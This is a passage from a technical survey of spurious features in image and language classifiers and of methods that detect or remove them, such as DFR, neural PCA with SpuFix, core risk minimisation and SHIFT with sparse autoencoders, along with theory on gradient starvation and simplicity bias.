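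*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) suggests that DFR can be improved by also refitting the pooling step before the last layer. A convolutional network computes features at many positions in the image and pools them into one vector, so a bird and its background can end up in the same entry. The paper's method adds an attention module that learns which positions to weight, and it gets better results than DFR from the same frozen network. Giving DFR extra convolutional capacity helped only modestly, so the advantage isn't due only to fitting more weights. Training the network itself with an objective meant to improve its features raised the scores of both methods further. Standard training often leaves a usable genuine feature in the representation, but a linear layer can't always fully separate it from the spurious one.

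## Can the spurious features behind each class be found and switched off?

Waterbirds and CelebA each come with labels for one spurious feature. ImageNet has a thousand classes with about 1,300 training images each, and no list of the objects and backgrounds that classifiers treat as evidence for each class. Labelling every image for every candidate feature isn't practical. However, the last layer's weights show which entries of the representation raise a class's logit, so people can inspect those entries instead and mark the ones that don't belong to the class. If switching off the marked entries works, the network doesn't need retraining.

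### Ranking the neurons behind a class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, applied this idea to 232 ImageNet classes. They used an adversarially trained or "robust" ResNet-50, meaning one that had trained on images altered to fool it. In such networks, single entries of the representation, also called neurons, often respond to things that people can recognise, such as wires or water. For class i and neuron j, they computed

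importance = w_ij × (average of φ_j(x) over the training images that the network assigns to class i)

Singla and Feizi ranked the neurons for each class by their average contribution to the class's logit and kept the top five, which gave 1,160 pairs of class and neuron. Five crowd workers judged each pair. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the images altered to activate the neuron more strongly. They then decided whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi counted a neuron as spurious for a class if the majority chose a separate object or the background, which happened for 160 pairs across 93 classes. All five neurons were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

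A verdict based on five images is useful only if the neuron responds to the same feature in other images. For each spurious neuron, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of the class that activated it most and had workers compare the top five with the bottom five. In 152 of 160 cases, most workers saw the same feature in both sets. The heatmaps can therefore serve as rough masks for many images that nobody has inspected.

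Singla and Feizi used these masks to test whether a standard ResNet-50 relied on the marked regions, adding mild noise to one region at a time. Without noise, the network recognised 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any genuine region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across four standard networks, noise on spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much on average as noise on genuine ones. This average comparison is unreliable because the two kinds of mask came from different sets of images and often overlapped. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) acknowledge both problems in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*.

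They also extended the crowd study to all thousand classes and found 630 spurious pairs in 357 classes. One neuron, which probably responds to mountains, is spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but genuine for "valley" and "volcano". Deleting it would help some classes and hurt others, so spurious features have to be switched off separately for each class.

Training the last layer so that each class depends on only a few neurons also makes inspection easier. Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021) found in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* that annotators could then name the pattern behind a neuron in 20% more cases. They also checked the annotators' judgments by editing images. Adding a chain-link fence to pictures of other things consistently made the classifier predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel".

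### Neural PCA

A neuron's average contribution is a poor way to find features that appear in only some of a class's images. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked for the directions in which a class's training images differ most. Their method, neural PCA, applies principal component analysis to each class separately, in four steps.

1. Multiply each entry of the representation by the class's last-layer weight, which gives a vector ψ_k(x) with entries w_kj·φ_j(x). The logit f_k(x) is the sum of these entries plus the constant b_k.
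2. Average ψ_k(x) over the training images of class k to get the mean vector m_k, and subtract it from each image's vector.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of the centred vectors and its eigenvectors v_1, …, v_D. These are perpendicular directions of length one, and the first is the direction in which the images vary most.
4. Write each centred vector as a sum along these directions, and add up its entries.

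The last step splits the logit into one contribution per component:

α_l(x) = (projection of ψ_k(x) − m_k onto v_l) × (sum of the entries of v_l)

f_k(x) = α_1(x) + α_2(x) + … + α_D(x) + (sum of the entries of m_k) + b_k

The last two terms are the same for every image. The decomposition is exact, so α_l(x) is how much component l raises or lowers the logit compared with an average image of the class.

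An example with invented numbers for "hummingbird" shows why this can succeed where averages fail. Suppose the weighted representation has two entries, one for the bird and one for the feeder. The bird entry is 6 in every hummingbird picture. The feeder entry is 4 in the 15% of pictures with a feeder and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.6. The bird's average contribution is ten times the feeder's, but only the feeder entry varies within the class, so the feeder is the first component. Its contribution α is 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 in pictures with a feeder and −0.6 in pictures without one.

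Neuhaus and colleagues applied neural PCA to the robust network that Singla and Feizi had used. For hummingbirds, the second component picked out the feeder and the third picked out parts of feeders, whereas the top five neurons had missed the feeder. The top five components also covered more varied groups of images than those neurons did. For the class "groom", four of the top five neurons picked out nearly the same pictures, yet crowd workers had called three of those neurons spurious and one genuine. However, Singla and colleagues list more spurious features overall, though by a looser criterion. Neural PCA could also overlook an object that looks much the same in every picture of a class, because it would add little variance, while a ranking by averages would put it near the top.

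The network has 2,048 components per class, too many to inspect. Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 with the most variance and, for each, altered a plain grey image to make α_l as large as possible. They kept the ten whose altered images the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. This favours harmful features, since a component passes only if its feature can trigger the prediction without a photograph. The labeller marked a component as spurious if a foreign object dominated the altered image and appeared consistently in the five training images with the highest α_l, and if the heatmaps fell mostly outside the class object. Labelling took 13 hours and, after a second person checked the results, left 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

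### Photographs of the spurious object alone

To check the labels on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the nine million images in OpenImages, a public photo collection, by α_l. For each component they checked, they took the 625 top-ranked images that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept those that did not show the class object but that three ordinary ImageNet classifiers also assigned to the class. This left between 77 and 179 photographs per class, including graffiti that all four networks classified as a freight car and leaves that they classified as a koala. Many of the hummingbird photographs showed red flowers, which parts of a feeder imitate. The search kept only images that all four networks misclassified, so it shows that such failures occur on ordinary photographs but not how common they are.

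A larger collection, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. Two people confirmed that each photograph showed the feature and not the class object, and at least two of the four networks had to predict the class. A network's score on a class is an AUC, which for "hummingbird" is the chance that a random test picture of a hummingbird gets a higher probability for "hummingbird" than a random picture from the collection. A network that ignores the spurious feature should score 1. Neuhaus and colleagues report the mean over the 100 classes.

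| Network | Training data | Score | Score with SpuFix | ImageNet accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4%, 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8%, 84.8% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1%, 81.1% |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1%, 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0%, 87.0% |
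| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 | 86.0%, 85.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L (CLIP) | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 0.879 | 0.884 | 87.8%, 87.9% |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, helps a good deal. One likely reason is that it has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network learns to tell the spurious object from the class it accompanies. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no label for a feeder and has to spread its probability over its thousand classes. ConvNeXt-L scores 0.943 and ViT-B 0.931 before fine-tuning on ImageNet, and both lose some of the benefit when fine-tuned on its coarser labels. Most other networks tested before and after fine-tuning lose some too, but two Swin transformers improve, from 0.808 to 0.877 and from 0.820 to 0.898. The best networks with CLIP-type pretraining on LAION-2B, a collection of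 two billion captioned images, also score around 0.9.

A network can have a high AUC and still misclassify many pictures, because the AUC depends only on which pictures get the higher probability. For "quill", where the spurious feature is handwriting, a ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k scores 0.93 but labels more than 70% of the quill-free pictures as quills. For "puck", it labels all of the puck-free pictures as pucks. Neuhaus and colleagues explain that the puck is tiny or invisible in most training pictures, so the network has learned the players and the rink instead of the puck. The collection is also biased against the four networks that helped select it, including the robust ResNet-50, since a picture could be included only if at least two of them misclassified it.

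### SpuFix

Once somebody has marked the spurious components, switching them off takes one subtraction. If S_k is the set of marked components for class k, SpuFix replaces the logit with

f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − sum over l in S_k of max(α_l(x), 0)

SpuFix removes only positive contributions. In the invented example, a hummingbird at a feeder has a logit of 10 (leaving out b_k), which SpuFix lowers to 6.6. A hummingbird without a feeder keeps its logit of 6, because its α for the feeder is negative. The logit for a feeder with no bird drops from 4 to 0.6. SpuFix leaves this 0.6 in place; it is the feeder's average contribution and part of the constant term. The correction therefore works best for spurious features that are rare within the class. If a feeder appeared in every hummingbird picture, its whole contribution would be in the constant term.

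On the robust ResNet-50, the mean score rises from 0.630 to 0.763, and 95 of the 100 classes improve. The gains are much larger for some classes, such as "bookshop" (0.332 to 0.932), where the spurious feature is a storefront, and "flagpole" (0.279 to 0.819), where it is an American flag. Accuracy on ImageNet falls by 0.6 points, partly because of classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", where the object is often missing from the cropped test picture and the network had been right only because of the context.

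This evaluation is somewhat circular because the test photographs were selected for a high α_l, which SpuFix reduces. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected ten more photographs each of feeders, Venetian buildings and canals, and American flags without consulting any network. SpuFix reduced the number that the robust network misclassified from 6 to 3 for "hummingbird", from 8 to 4 for "gondola" and from 7 to 0 for "flagpole". Thirty photographs is a small sample, but the effect is clearly not just a product of the selection.

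Other networks have different representations, so SpuFix needs a matching direction in each of them, but it needs no further human judgement. For each marked component, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in the new network's weighted representation that varies most closely with α_l over the class's training images. This direction has a closed form, the sum of the centred vectors weighted by α_l, scaled to length one. The matched directions aren't perpendicular, so SpuFix first uses a least-squares fit to divide the image's vector among them, then removes the positive parts as before.

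The gains on these networks are much smaller. ViT-B improves from 0.850 to 0.859, which closes 6% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 36% for the robust ResNet-50. Having less room to improve can't be the only reason, because VOLO-D5 starts higher than ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet alone (0.882 against 0.803) and still gains more (0.025 against 0.016). Perhaps a single matched direction captures only part of the spurious feature in a network that stores it differently, or perhaps these networks have spurious features of their own that nobody has marked. SpuFix barely reduces accuracy, so there is little reason not to apply it, but strong models keep most of their reliance on spurious features.

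SpuFix needs no additional labels on images, unlike DFR, but it does need the set S_k, which is itself a list of labels. Neuhaus and colleagues don't count this list when they describe the method as needing no additional labels, though a person had to judge about 10,000 components to make it. SpuFix's advantage is that this work takes only thirteen hours for a dataset of more than a million images, and the same list then serves dozens of networks. The labelling would be harder in fields such as medicine, where a layperson can't tell whether a highlighted region belongs to the class. The method would also miss features that heatmaps can't show. Singla and Feizi give gender and race as examples of such features for their own method, which relies on similar pictures.

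### Is complete removal desirable?

Instead of correcting a finished network, Singla and colleagues used the crowd workers' judgements to train a new one. Their core risk minimisation (CoRM) asks the network to predict the class while noise covers everything outside the genuine regions:

minimise: average of loss(f(x + z·(1 − c)), y)

Here z is random Gaussian noise and c is a mask that is 1 on genuine pixels and 0 elsewhere. When nobody knows where the genuine feature is, the mask is set to 1 everywhere, so the noise vanishes and the formula becomes standard training. Networks overfitted to the noise, so Singla and colleagues left it out of a random half of the batches. They also penalized the gradient of the loss with respect to pixels where the mask is 0, which makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in those pixels.

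They trained ResNet-50s with and without these changes and averaged four runs of each. They measured accuracy with noise on the non-genuine regions ("core accuracy") and with noise on the genuine ones ("spurious accuracy").

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Noise only | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| Gradient penalty only | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
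| Noise and gradient penalty | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

Core accuracy rises by almost 12 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. However, the test adds the same kind of noise to the same kind of region as the training did, so the network may only have learned to tolerate noisy backgrounds. Spurious accuracy falls by three points, which suggests a real shift toward genuine features, but it varies by about that much between runs. A test on photographs of empty feeders would be more convincing. The noise-based measure and Spurious ImageNet also sometimes disagree. Transformers rely more on spurious regions than convolutional networks do according to the noise-based measure, but Neuhaus and colleagues see no clear difference between them on Spurious ImageNet.

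CoRM deliberately does not ban spurious features, because they can sometimes help. Singla and colleagues give the example of a matchstick, whose flame is not part of it but can be so bright that nothing else in the image identifies the matchstick. They looked for such cases in a robust ResNet-50 by comparing the images that the network correctly assigned to a class with those that it wrongly assigned to it. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious neurons more and the genuine neurons less, so the spurious features were apparently causing the mistakes. In one example, the network mistook a fireboat for an airship because of what seems to be a cloudy sky. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and spurious features apparently helped the network to recognise true members of the class. The remaining 223 of the 324 classes they could examine fit neither pattern.

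Singla and colleagues conclude that removing spurious features completely may have unintended consequences and that each class needs its own analysis. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared activations without removing any features. SpuFix does remove spurious features, and accuracy then falls slightly, mostly in classes like "puck", which is consistent with their warning. A spurious feature can be both harmful and useful. The rink causes a network to detect pucks that aren't there, but it is also the only way to identify a puck too small to see.

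So whether to remove a feature depends on where the network will be used. A photo archive resembles ImageNet, so flames will still help the network find matchsticks there. A system that triggers an action whenever it detects a matchstick must not mistake a flame alone for one, even if it then misses some matchsticks. The two-feature predictor from earlier has the same trade-off between worst-case and average accuracy, and none of the methods for finding spurious features can determine which matters more.

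### Correcting a network with counterexamples

Marking components works only if the network represents the spurious feature in a separate component. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by asking for judgements about edited images. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it.) The paper's method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, repeats the following steps.

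1. Take a training image and choose a different class as the target.
2. Let a generative model alter the image as little as possible until the classifier predicts the target class.
3. Ask a teacher whether the alteration changed the genuine feature.
4. If it did not, add the altered image to the training data under its original label.
5. Retrain the classifier.

Suppose a classifier has learned to associate blond hair with women. To change its prediction to "not blond", the generative model may turn a blond woman into a blond man. The teacher still labels the hair as blond, so the picture joins the training set as an example of the missing group, blond men. This works even if the original data contain no blond men, in which case DFR has none to balance the groups with.

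Bender and colleagues compared methods on five tasks with small training sets. The first four had 1,000 images and a strong spurious correlation. The follicle images come from a real toxicity test in rats. A follicle's stage depends on its layers of cells but also correlates with its size. The figures are accuracies averaged over the four groups, a less strict measure than worst-group accuracy. RR-ClArC is a competing method that penalises the network's sensitivity to a known spurious direction.

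| Task and spurious feature | Original | DFR | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; copyright tag | 51.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells; hospital | 55.3% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle stage; follicle size | 65.9% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

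The new method comes first on four of the five tasks, even though its competitors had perfect group labels. But the teacher was an "oracle", a second network trained on additional data without the artificial spurious correlation. Anyone who had those data could train on them directly. The oracle may also pass on ordinary knowledge from its larger training set. Bender and colleagues found the method helped even when there was no spurious correlation to remove. They attribute this to other, unknown spurious features, but extra knowledge from the oracle would explain it equally well.

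A human teacher was tested only on the squares, at a weaker correlation, and improved the classifier, though less than the oracle did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance level, so the benefit comes from the judgements, not the extra images. The method also depends heavily on the generative model. Two of the three alternatives that Bender and colleagues tried produced no improvement on the squares, and none of the three helped on the cancer images. Starting from UNI, a large pretrained pathology model, shrank the method's advantage on the cancer task. Fitting only a linear classifier gave 70.6%, DFR 73.6% and counterfactual distillation 75.2%.

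The method needs no labels for the spurious feature, and the teacher doesn't have to know beforehand what that feature is. It still uses human information, because each accepted answer puts a class label on an image that breaks the spurious correlation. The number of answers grows with the number of images. Neuhaus and colleagues needed ten judgments per class.

### Switching off sparse features in language models

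Text has no heatmaps of feeders, and the neurons of a language model are rarely interpretable one by one. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector x inside the model as a sum of learned directions:

x = f_1(x)·v_1 + f_2(x)·v_2 + … + b + ε(x)

Most of the coefficients f_i(x) are zero for any input, and ε(x) is the part of x that the sum does not reproduce. Marks and colleagues learned 64 times as many directions as x has entries. Crowd workers found these "sparse features" much easier to interpret than neurons.

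Their method, SHIFT, first estimates how strongly each feature affects the classifier's output. The exact effect of a feature with value a is the change in the output m when a is set to zero. Computing it separately for every feature would take too long, so they use the slope of m instead:

estimated effect ≈ (0 − a) × (slope of m with respect to a)

They average the slope over ten points between zero and a, which makes the estimate more accurate. A person then examines the features with the largest effects, judges which are irrelevant to the task, and sets those to zero.

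The test used short professional biographies and Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses, and gender predicted profession perfectly in its training data. The table gives accuracy on balanced data, where 50% accuracy for gender means the output carries no information about gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
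|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly predicted gender, but the language model's representation held enough information about profession for the classifier to reach 88.5% accuracy after the edit. Retraining it on the same biased biographies, with the gender features switched off, brought it close to the oracle. DFR can't handle this setting, because no training example separates gender from profession. Removing the features a person chose also gave a better worst-group result than removing features chosen automatically using balanced data. Removing neurons instead left much of the gender information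 in place, which suggests that how the representation is decomposed matters as much as the person's judgement about what to remove.

Marks and colleagues argue for removing a signal if nobody intended the classifier to use it, however well it predicts. This differs from the reason for removing matchsticks. By their standard, gender should be removed even if every nurse the classifier will ever see is a woman. The biographies are a favourable test, though, because a person can recognise a feature that responds to "she" or "her" at a glance. Subtler signals would be harder to judge. The edit also can't change anything in the error term ε(x), which accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

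Later work has mostly turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) scores an autoencoder by the share of the lost accuracy that removing the spurious features recovers:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (oracle accuracy − accuracy before)

Applied to the profession accuracies above, this gives 0.86 for SHIFT and 0.44 for the neurons. The benchmark replaces the person with an automatic ranking based on a probe, a linear classifier for the spurious concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) tried using a language model to judge the features, on Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. Scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81, so it made little difference to how autoencoders ranked. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the biography experiment and chose features by their measured effect on a balanced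 set. These shortcuts are reasonable for comparing autoencoders, but a gender probe or a balanced set requires someone to know about the gender problem and label it, and SHIFT was attractive mainly because it needed neither.

The test was still in use in 2026, when *Aligned Training* reported that a new way of training autoencoders scored better on it than the standard one at every level of sparsity for Pythia-160M. A good score shows that an autoencoder keeps a known concept in separate features, but not that a person could find an unknown concept in a large model.

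Spurious features may be hard to switch off in image models. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed, one at a time, eight sparse features that marked relevant parts of aircraft pictures. Suppressing a feature at the position where it was most active lowered the logit of the correct class by 0.007 on average. Suppressing it everywhere in the image lowered the logit by 0.098, still far less than blurring the corresponding part of the picture did. The classifier's evidence is evidently spread over many features, so switching off a spurious object would require finding most of the features that represent it.

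The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of an image model from different random seeds and matched their features by direction. Removing a feature had nearly the same effect on the model's output as removing its match for only 12% to 70% of the matched pairs of features, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. A list of spurious features may therefore be valid only for the autoencoder it was made from.

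## How do the two kinds of feature compete during training?

SpuFix and SHIFT correct a network after training, so they work only if the trained network contains a genuine feature it can use. That depends on how genuine and spurious features compete during training. Learning either kind lowers the same loss, so the more one has lowered it, the less the other can.

### Gradient starvation

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the network has a single logit f(x), which is positive when it predicts +1. The logistic loss on an example is

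loss = ln(1 + exp(−y·f(x)))

Gradient descent changes the last-layer weight of entry φ_j in proportion to

average over examples of y·φ_j(x)·r(x), where r(x) = 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x)))

The factor r(x) is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. It starts near 0.5 and approaches 0 as the network becomes confident in the right label. The same r(x) multiplies every weight's update, including those in earlier layers. So once one feature has made the network confident about an example, that example barely changes the weight of any other feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case of this, in which features that occur often within a class slow the learning of rarer ones.

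The effect can be strong. Suppose both features match the label in every example, but the spurious feature takes values of ±4 and the genuine one ±1, the same difference in scale as in Idrissi and colleagues' toy problem. If both weights start at zero, the spurious weight grows four times as fast, and each unit of it moves the logit four times as far. The genuine feature therefore supplies one seventeenth of the logit, however long training lasts, whereas it would supply all of it if the spurious feature were absent.

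Examples that break the spurious correlation help the network learn the genuine feature. In the earlier example with 95% and 90% reliability, r(x) is 0.5 everywhere before training, and the update to the genuine weight is proportional to 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.40. Suppose the spurious weight reaches its final value first. Then r(x) is 0.05 where the spurious feature is right and 0.95 where it is wrong, which averages 0.095. The update to the genuine weight is now proportional to 0.095 × 0.80 = 0.076, or 19% of its original size, and half of it comes from the 5% of examples that break the correlation. The genuine weight still reaches 2.20, but it takes longer.

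In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derive the same slowdown for nonlinear features. They assume that one part of the network has fully learned the spurious feature and that the rest contributes nothing yet. If the spurious feature matches the label in a fraction λ of the examples, the gradient for the genuine feature is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ). This factor is 0.96 when λ is 60%, 0.64 at 80%, 0.19 at 95% and 0.04 at 99%. At 100% it is zero, which fits the earlier theoretical result that the spurious feature inevitably dominates at maximal correlation.

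Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, prove a result about the end of training rather than its speed. They study very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of their parameters. A "feature" in their theory is not a bird or a feeder but a direction in this linear approximation, with a strength s_j and a response z_j, which measures how much the trained network uses it. Feature i starves feature j if

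dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0

so that making feature i stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature j. They prove that this happens with two features of unequal strength in a two-class task, if the training examples couple the features slightly and training uses the logistic loss with weight decay. The approximation keeps the network's features fixed during training, so the theorem concerns reliance. It cannot show whether an ordinary network would fail to represent the weaker feature.

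Their simplest experiment uses points in a plane and a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the two classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opens a gap of 0.1 between the classes. The horizontal coordinate alone is then enough to separate them, and the network uses only that coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, the Adam optimiser and other architectures did not restore the curved boundary.

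Pezeshki and colleagues also test networks on coloured digits, but this is weaker evidence for starvation. In training, the colour matches the label about 85% of the time, while the digit's shape matches only 75% of the time because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Even a predictor that weighted both features perfectly would therefore follow the colour. Their proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large logits. It is one of several changes to the training objective that aim to keep networks learning weaker features.

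### Simplicity can outweigh reliability

In the calculation above, the spurious feature was easier only because of its scale. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) instead measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because the two classes alternate along a line in five separate regions.

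They trained networks on data with one linear feature and many 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To measure reliance on a feature, they shuffled its values across examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the 5-slab features, even when there were 249 of them, did not change the predictions or visibly change the distribution of the logits. The networks could have learned the 5-slab features, because they reached 100% accuracy when trained on data without the linear feature.

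Networks also relied on the simple feature when it was the less reliable one. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uninformative for 10% of examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, and combined it with 7-slab features that were always right. Small networks scored 94% to 95% on new data, and shuffling the linear feature cut their accuracy to 50%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

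These networks classified 98% to nearly 100% of their training examples correctly. The linear feature alone could not achieve this, so the networks had apparently memorised most of the examples that the feature left undecided. Memorising an example lowers r(x) just as learning a genuine feature would, so it also removes the gradient that exceptions could have supplied.

Shah and colleagues prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and two informative inputs, one linear and one 3-slab. After a constant number of training steps, the network relies almost entirely on the linear input, and its weights on the 3-slab input have hardly moved from their random starting values. The proof doesn't cover long training, but *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that on stacked digits and photographs, accuracy on data without the correlation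 did not rise late in training. It also suggests that a network that can fit its training set with simple features alone may lose the random features it started with.

Shah and colleagues measured only outputs, whereas Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured what linear classifiers could decode from a network before and after training. The measurement before training is needed because random layers already preserve a good deal of information. In one experiment, each image showed a large letter made of copies of a small one. A linear classifier using the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

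They also used pictures of shapes with different colours and textures. Colour was the most decodable from the untrained network, followed by shape and then texture. When two features both predicted the label, the one that was more decodable before training was also more decodable afterwards. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly decodable after 90 passes through the data, while shape was less decodable in some layers than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was more decodable. Training can therefore make a feature less decodable even when that feature predicts every label.

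Their clearest case of a lost feature uses strings of 32 binary digits and a five-layer network. One half of each string contained an easy, linear feature, and the other half contained a harder one that required an exclusive-or. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time. Classifiers could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear classifiers did little better than linear ones, so a new last layer could not have recovered the feature when it was unused. However, the training set had just 256 examples, so only about 50 would have contradicted the easy feature when it matched 80% of the time.

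### Unlimited data turns the loss into a delay

Qiu and colleagues varied difficulty and correlation separately. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The genuine feature is a function of some positions and always equals the label. The spurious feature is a function of other positions, usually a simpler one, and equals the label in a share λ of examples. The remaining positions are noise. They used two kinds of function:

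parity: x_1·x_2·…·x_d

staircase: +1 if x_1 + x_1·x_2 + … + x_1·x_2·…·x_d ≥ 0, otherwise −1

Knowing only some of the positions in a parity gives no information about the answer. The gradient towards a parity at the start of training therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of positions grows, so a parity of four positions has a large head start over one of ten. A staircase is easier because its short terms help the network find the longer ones.

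A two-layer network with 100 hidden units, trained from random weights on fresh examples throughout, eventually learned the genuine feature perfectly, even at λ = 0.99. Simpler spurious features generally delayed this learning longer, but even one almost as complex as the genuine feature caused some delay. The delay changed little as the correlation rose to about 0.8, then increased sharply. The network learned the spurious feature before the genuine one in the parity task, but learned parts of both at the same time in the staircase task.

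With a fixed training set, the delay permanently reduced how well networks learned the genuine feature. Qiu and colleagues measured this with a correlation, where 1 means always right and 0 means chance.

| Task | No spurious correlation | Spurious correlation | New last layer on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircases, λ = 0.90, 60,000 examples | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Cats and dogs, with cars and trucks as the spurious half, λ = 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.55 |

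A new last layer recovered about half of the loss on the photographs and less than a third on the staircases. The rest of the genuine feature was either missing from the representation or not in a form that a linear layer could use.

### Separate neurons and persistent weights

Qiu and colleagues could see which positions in the strings each hidden neuron used. One group of neurons soon acquired large weights on the spurious positions, and almost all of these neurons stayed specialised in the spurious feature. The other group gradually built up weights on the genuine positions.

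Images have no such positions, so Qiu and colleagues fitted one new last layer to predict the genuine feature and another to predict the spurious one, then counted the neurons with large weights in each. On Waterbirds, the layers used 135 and 72 neurons and shared 6. On CelebA, they used 149 and 134 and shared 12. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence of two separate subnetworks, but random selections of these sizes from the 2,048 neurons in a ResNet-50's representation would share about 5 and 10. The counts show that each feature can be decoded from a fairly small set of neurons, but they don't show that training keeps the sets apart. Le and colleagues found single neurons that responded to both the lesion and the patch.

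The spurious feature often keeps its weight after the network has learned the genuine one. Let γ_c be the contribution of the genuine feature to the logit for the correct label, and γ_s that of the spurious feature when it is right. The average loss is then

λ·ln(1 + exp(−γ_c − γ_s)) + (1 − λ)·ln(1 + exp(−γ_c + γ_s))

If the network has learned nothing about the genuine feature, the best γ_s is ln(λ/(1 − λ)), or 2.94 at 95% correlation. Setting the derivative to zero shows that as γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls only to half that value, 1.47. (Qiu and colleagues write that it goes to zero in the limit.) A network can therefore classify every training example correctly by the genuine feature and still lower its loss by keeping a substantial weight on the spurious one. At 60% correlation, the best γ_s falls from 0.41 to 0.20, so keeping that weight lowers the loss much less. In the experiments,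 the spurious feature faded from the representation at λ near 0.6 but persisted at high λ, even with regularisation.

Balanced data remove this incentive, which explains why DFR works. In the parity task, the average last-layer weight was 1.53 for genuine neurons and 0.97 for spurious ones. Refitting the layer on balanced data changed these to 0.57 and 0.01. Refitting it on the original, correlated data gave 0.57 and 0.16, which also reduced the relative weight of the spurious neurons, but by less.

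### When the genuine feature is easier

A spurious feature is not always easier to learn than the genuine one, and Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, argue that it does damage only when it is easier. They measure difficulty by prediction depth. At each layer of a trained network, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image according to the training images with the most similar activations at that layer. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this label no longer changes. An image with a low prediction depth is easy for that network.

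A ResNet-18 was trained on Dominoes images in which both halves predicted the label perfectly, and the spurious half was then blacked out. The numbers in brackets are mean prediction depths.

| Genuine half | Accuracy with a harder spurious half | Accuracy with an easier spurious half |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes (3.9) | 99.0%, photographs (6.8) | 50.8%, digits (2.2) |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3%, photographs (6.8) | 50.5%, digits (2.2) |
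| Digits (2.2) | 99.5%, photographs (6.8) | 68.8%, characters with a white patch (1.1) |

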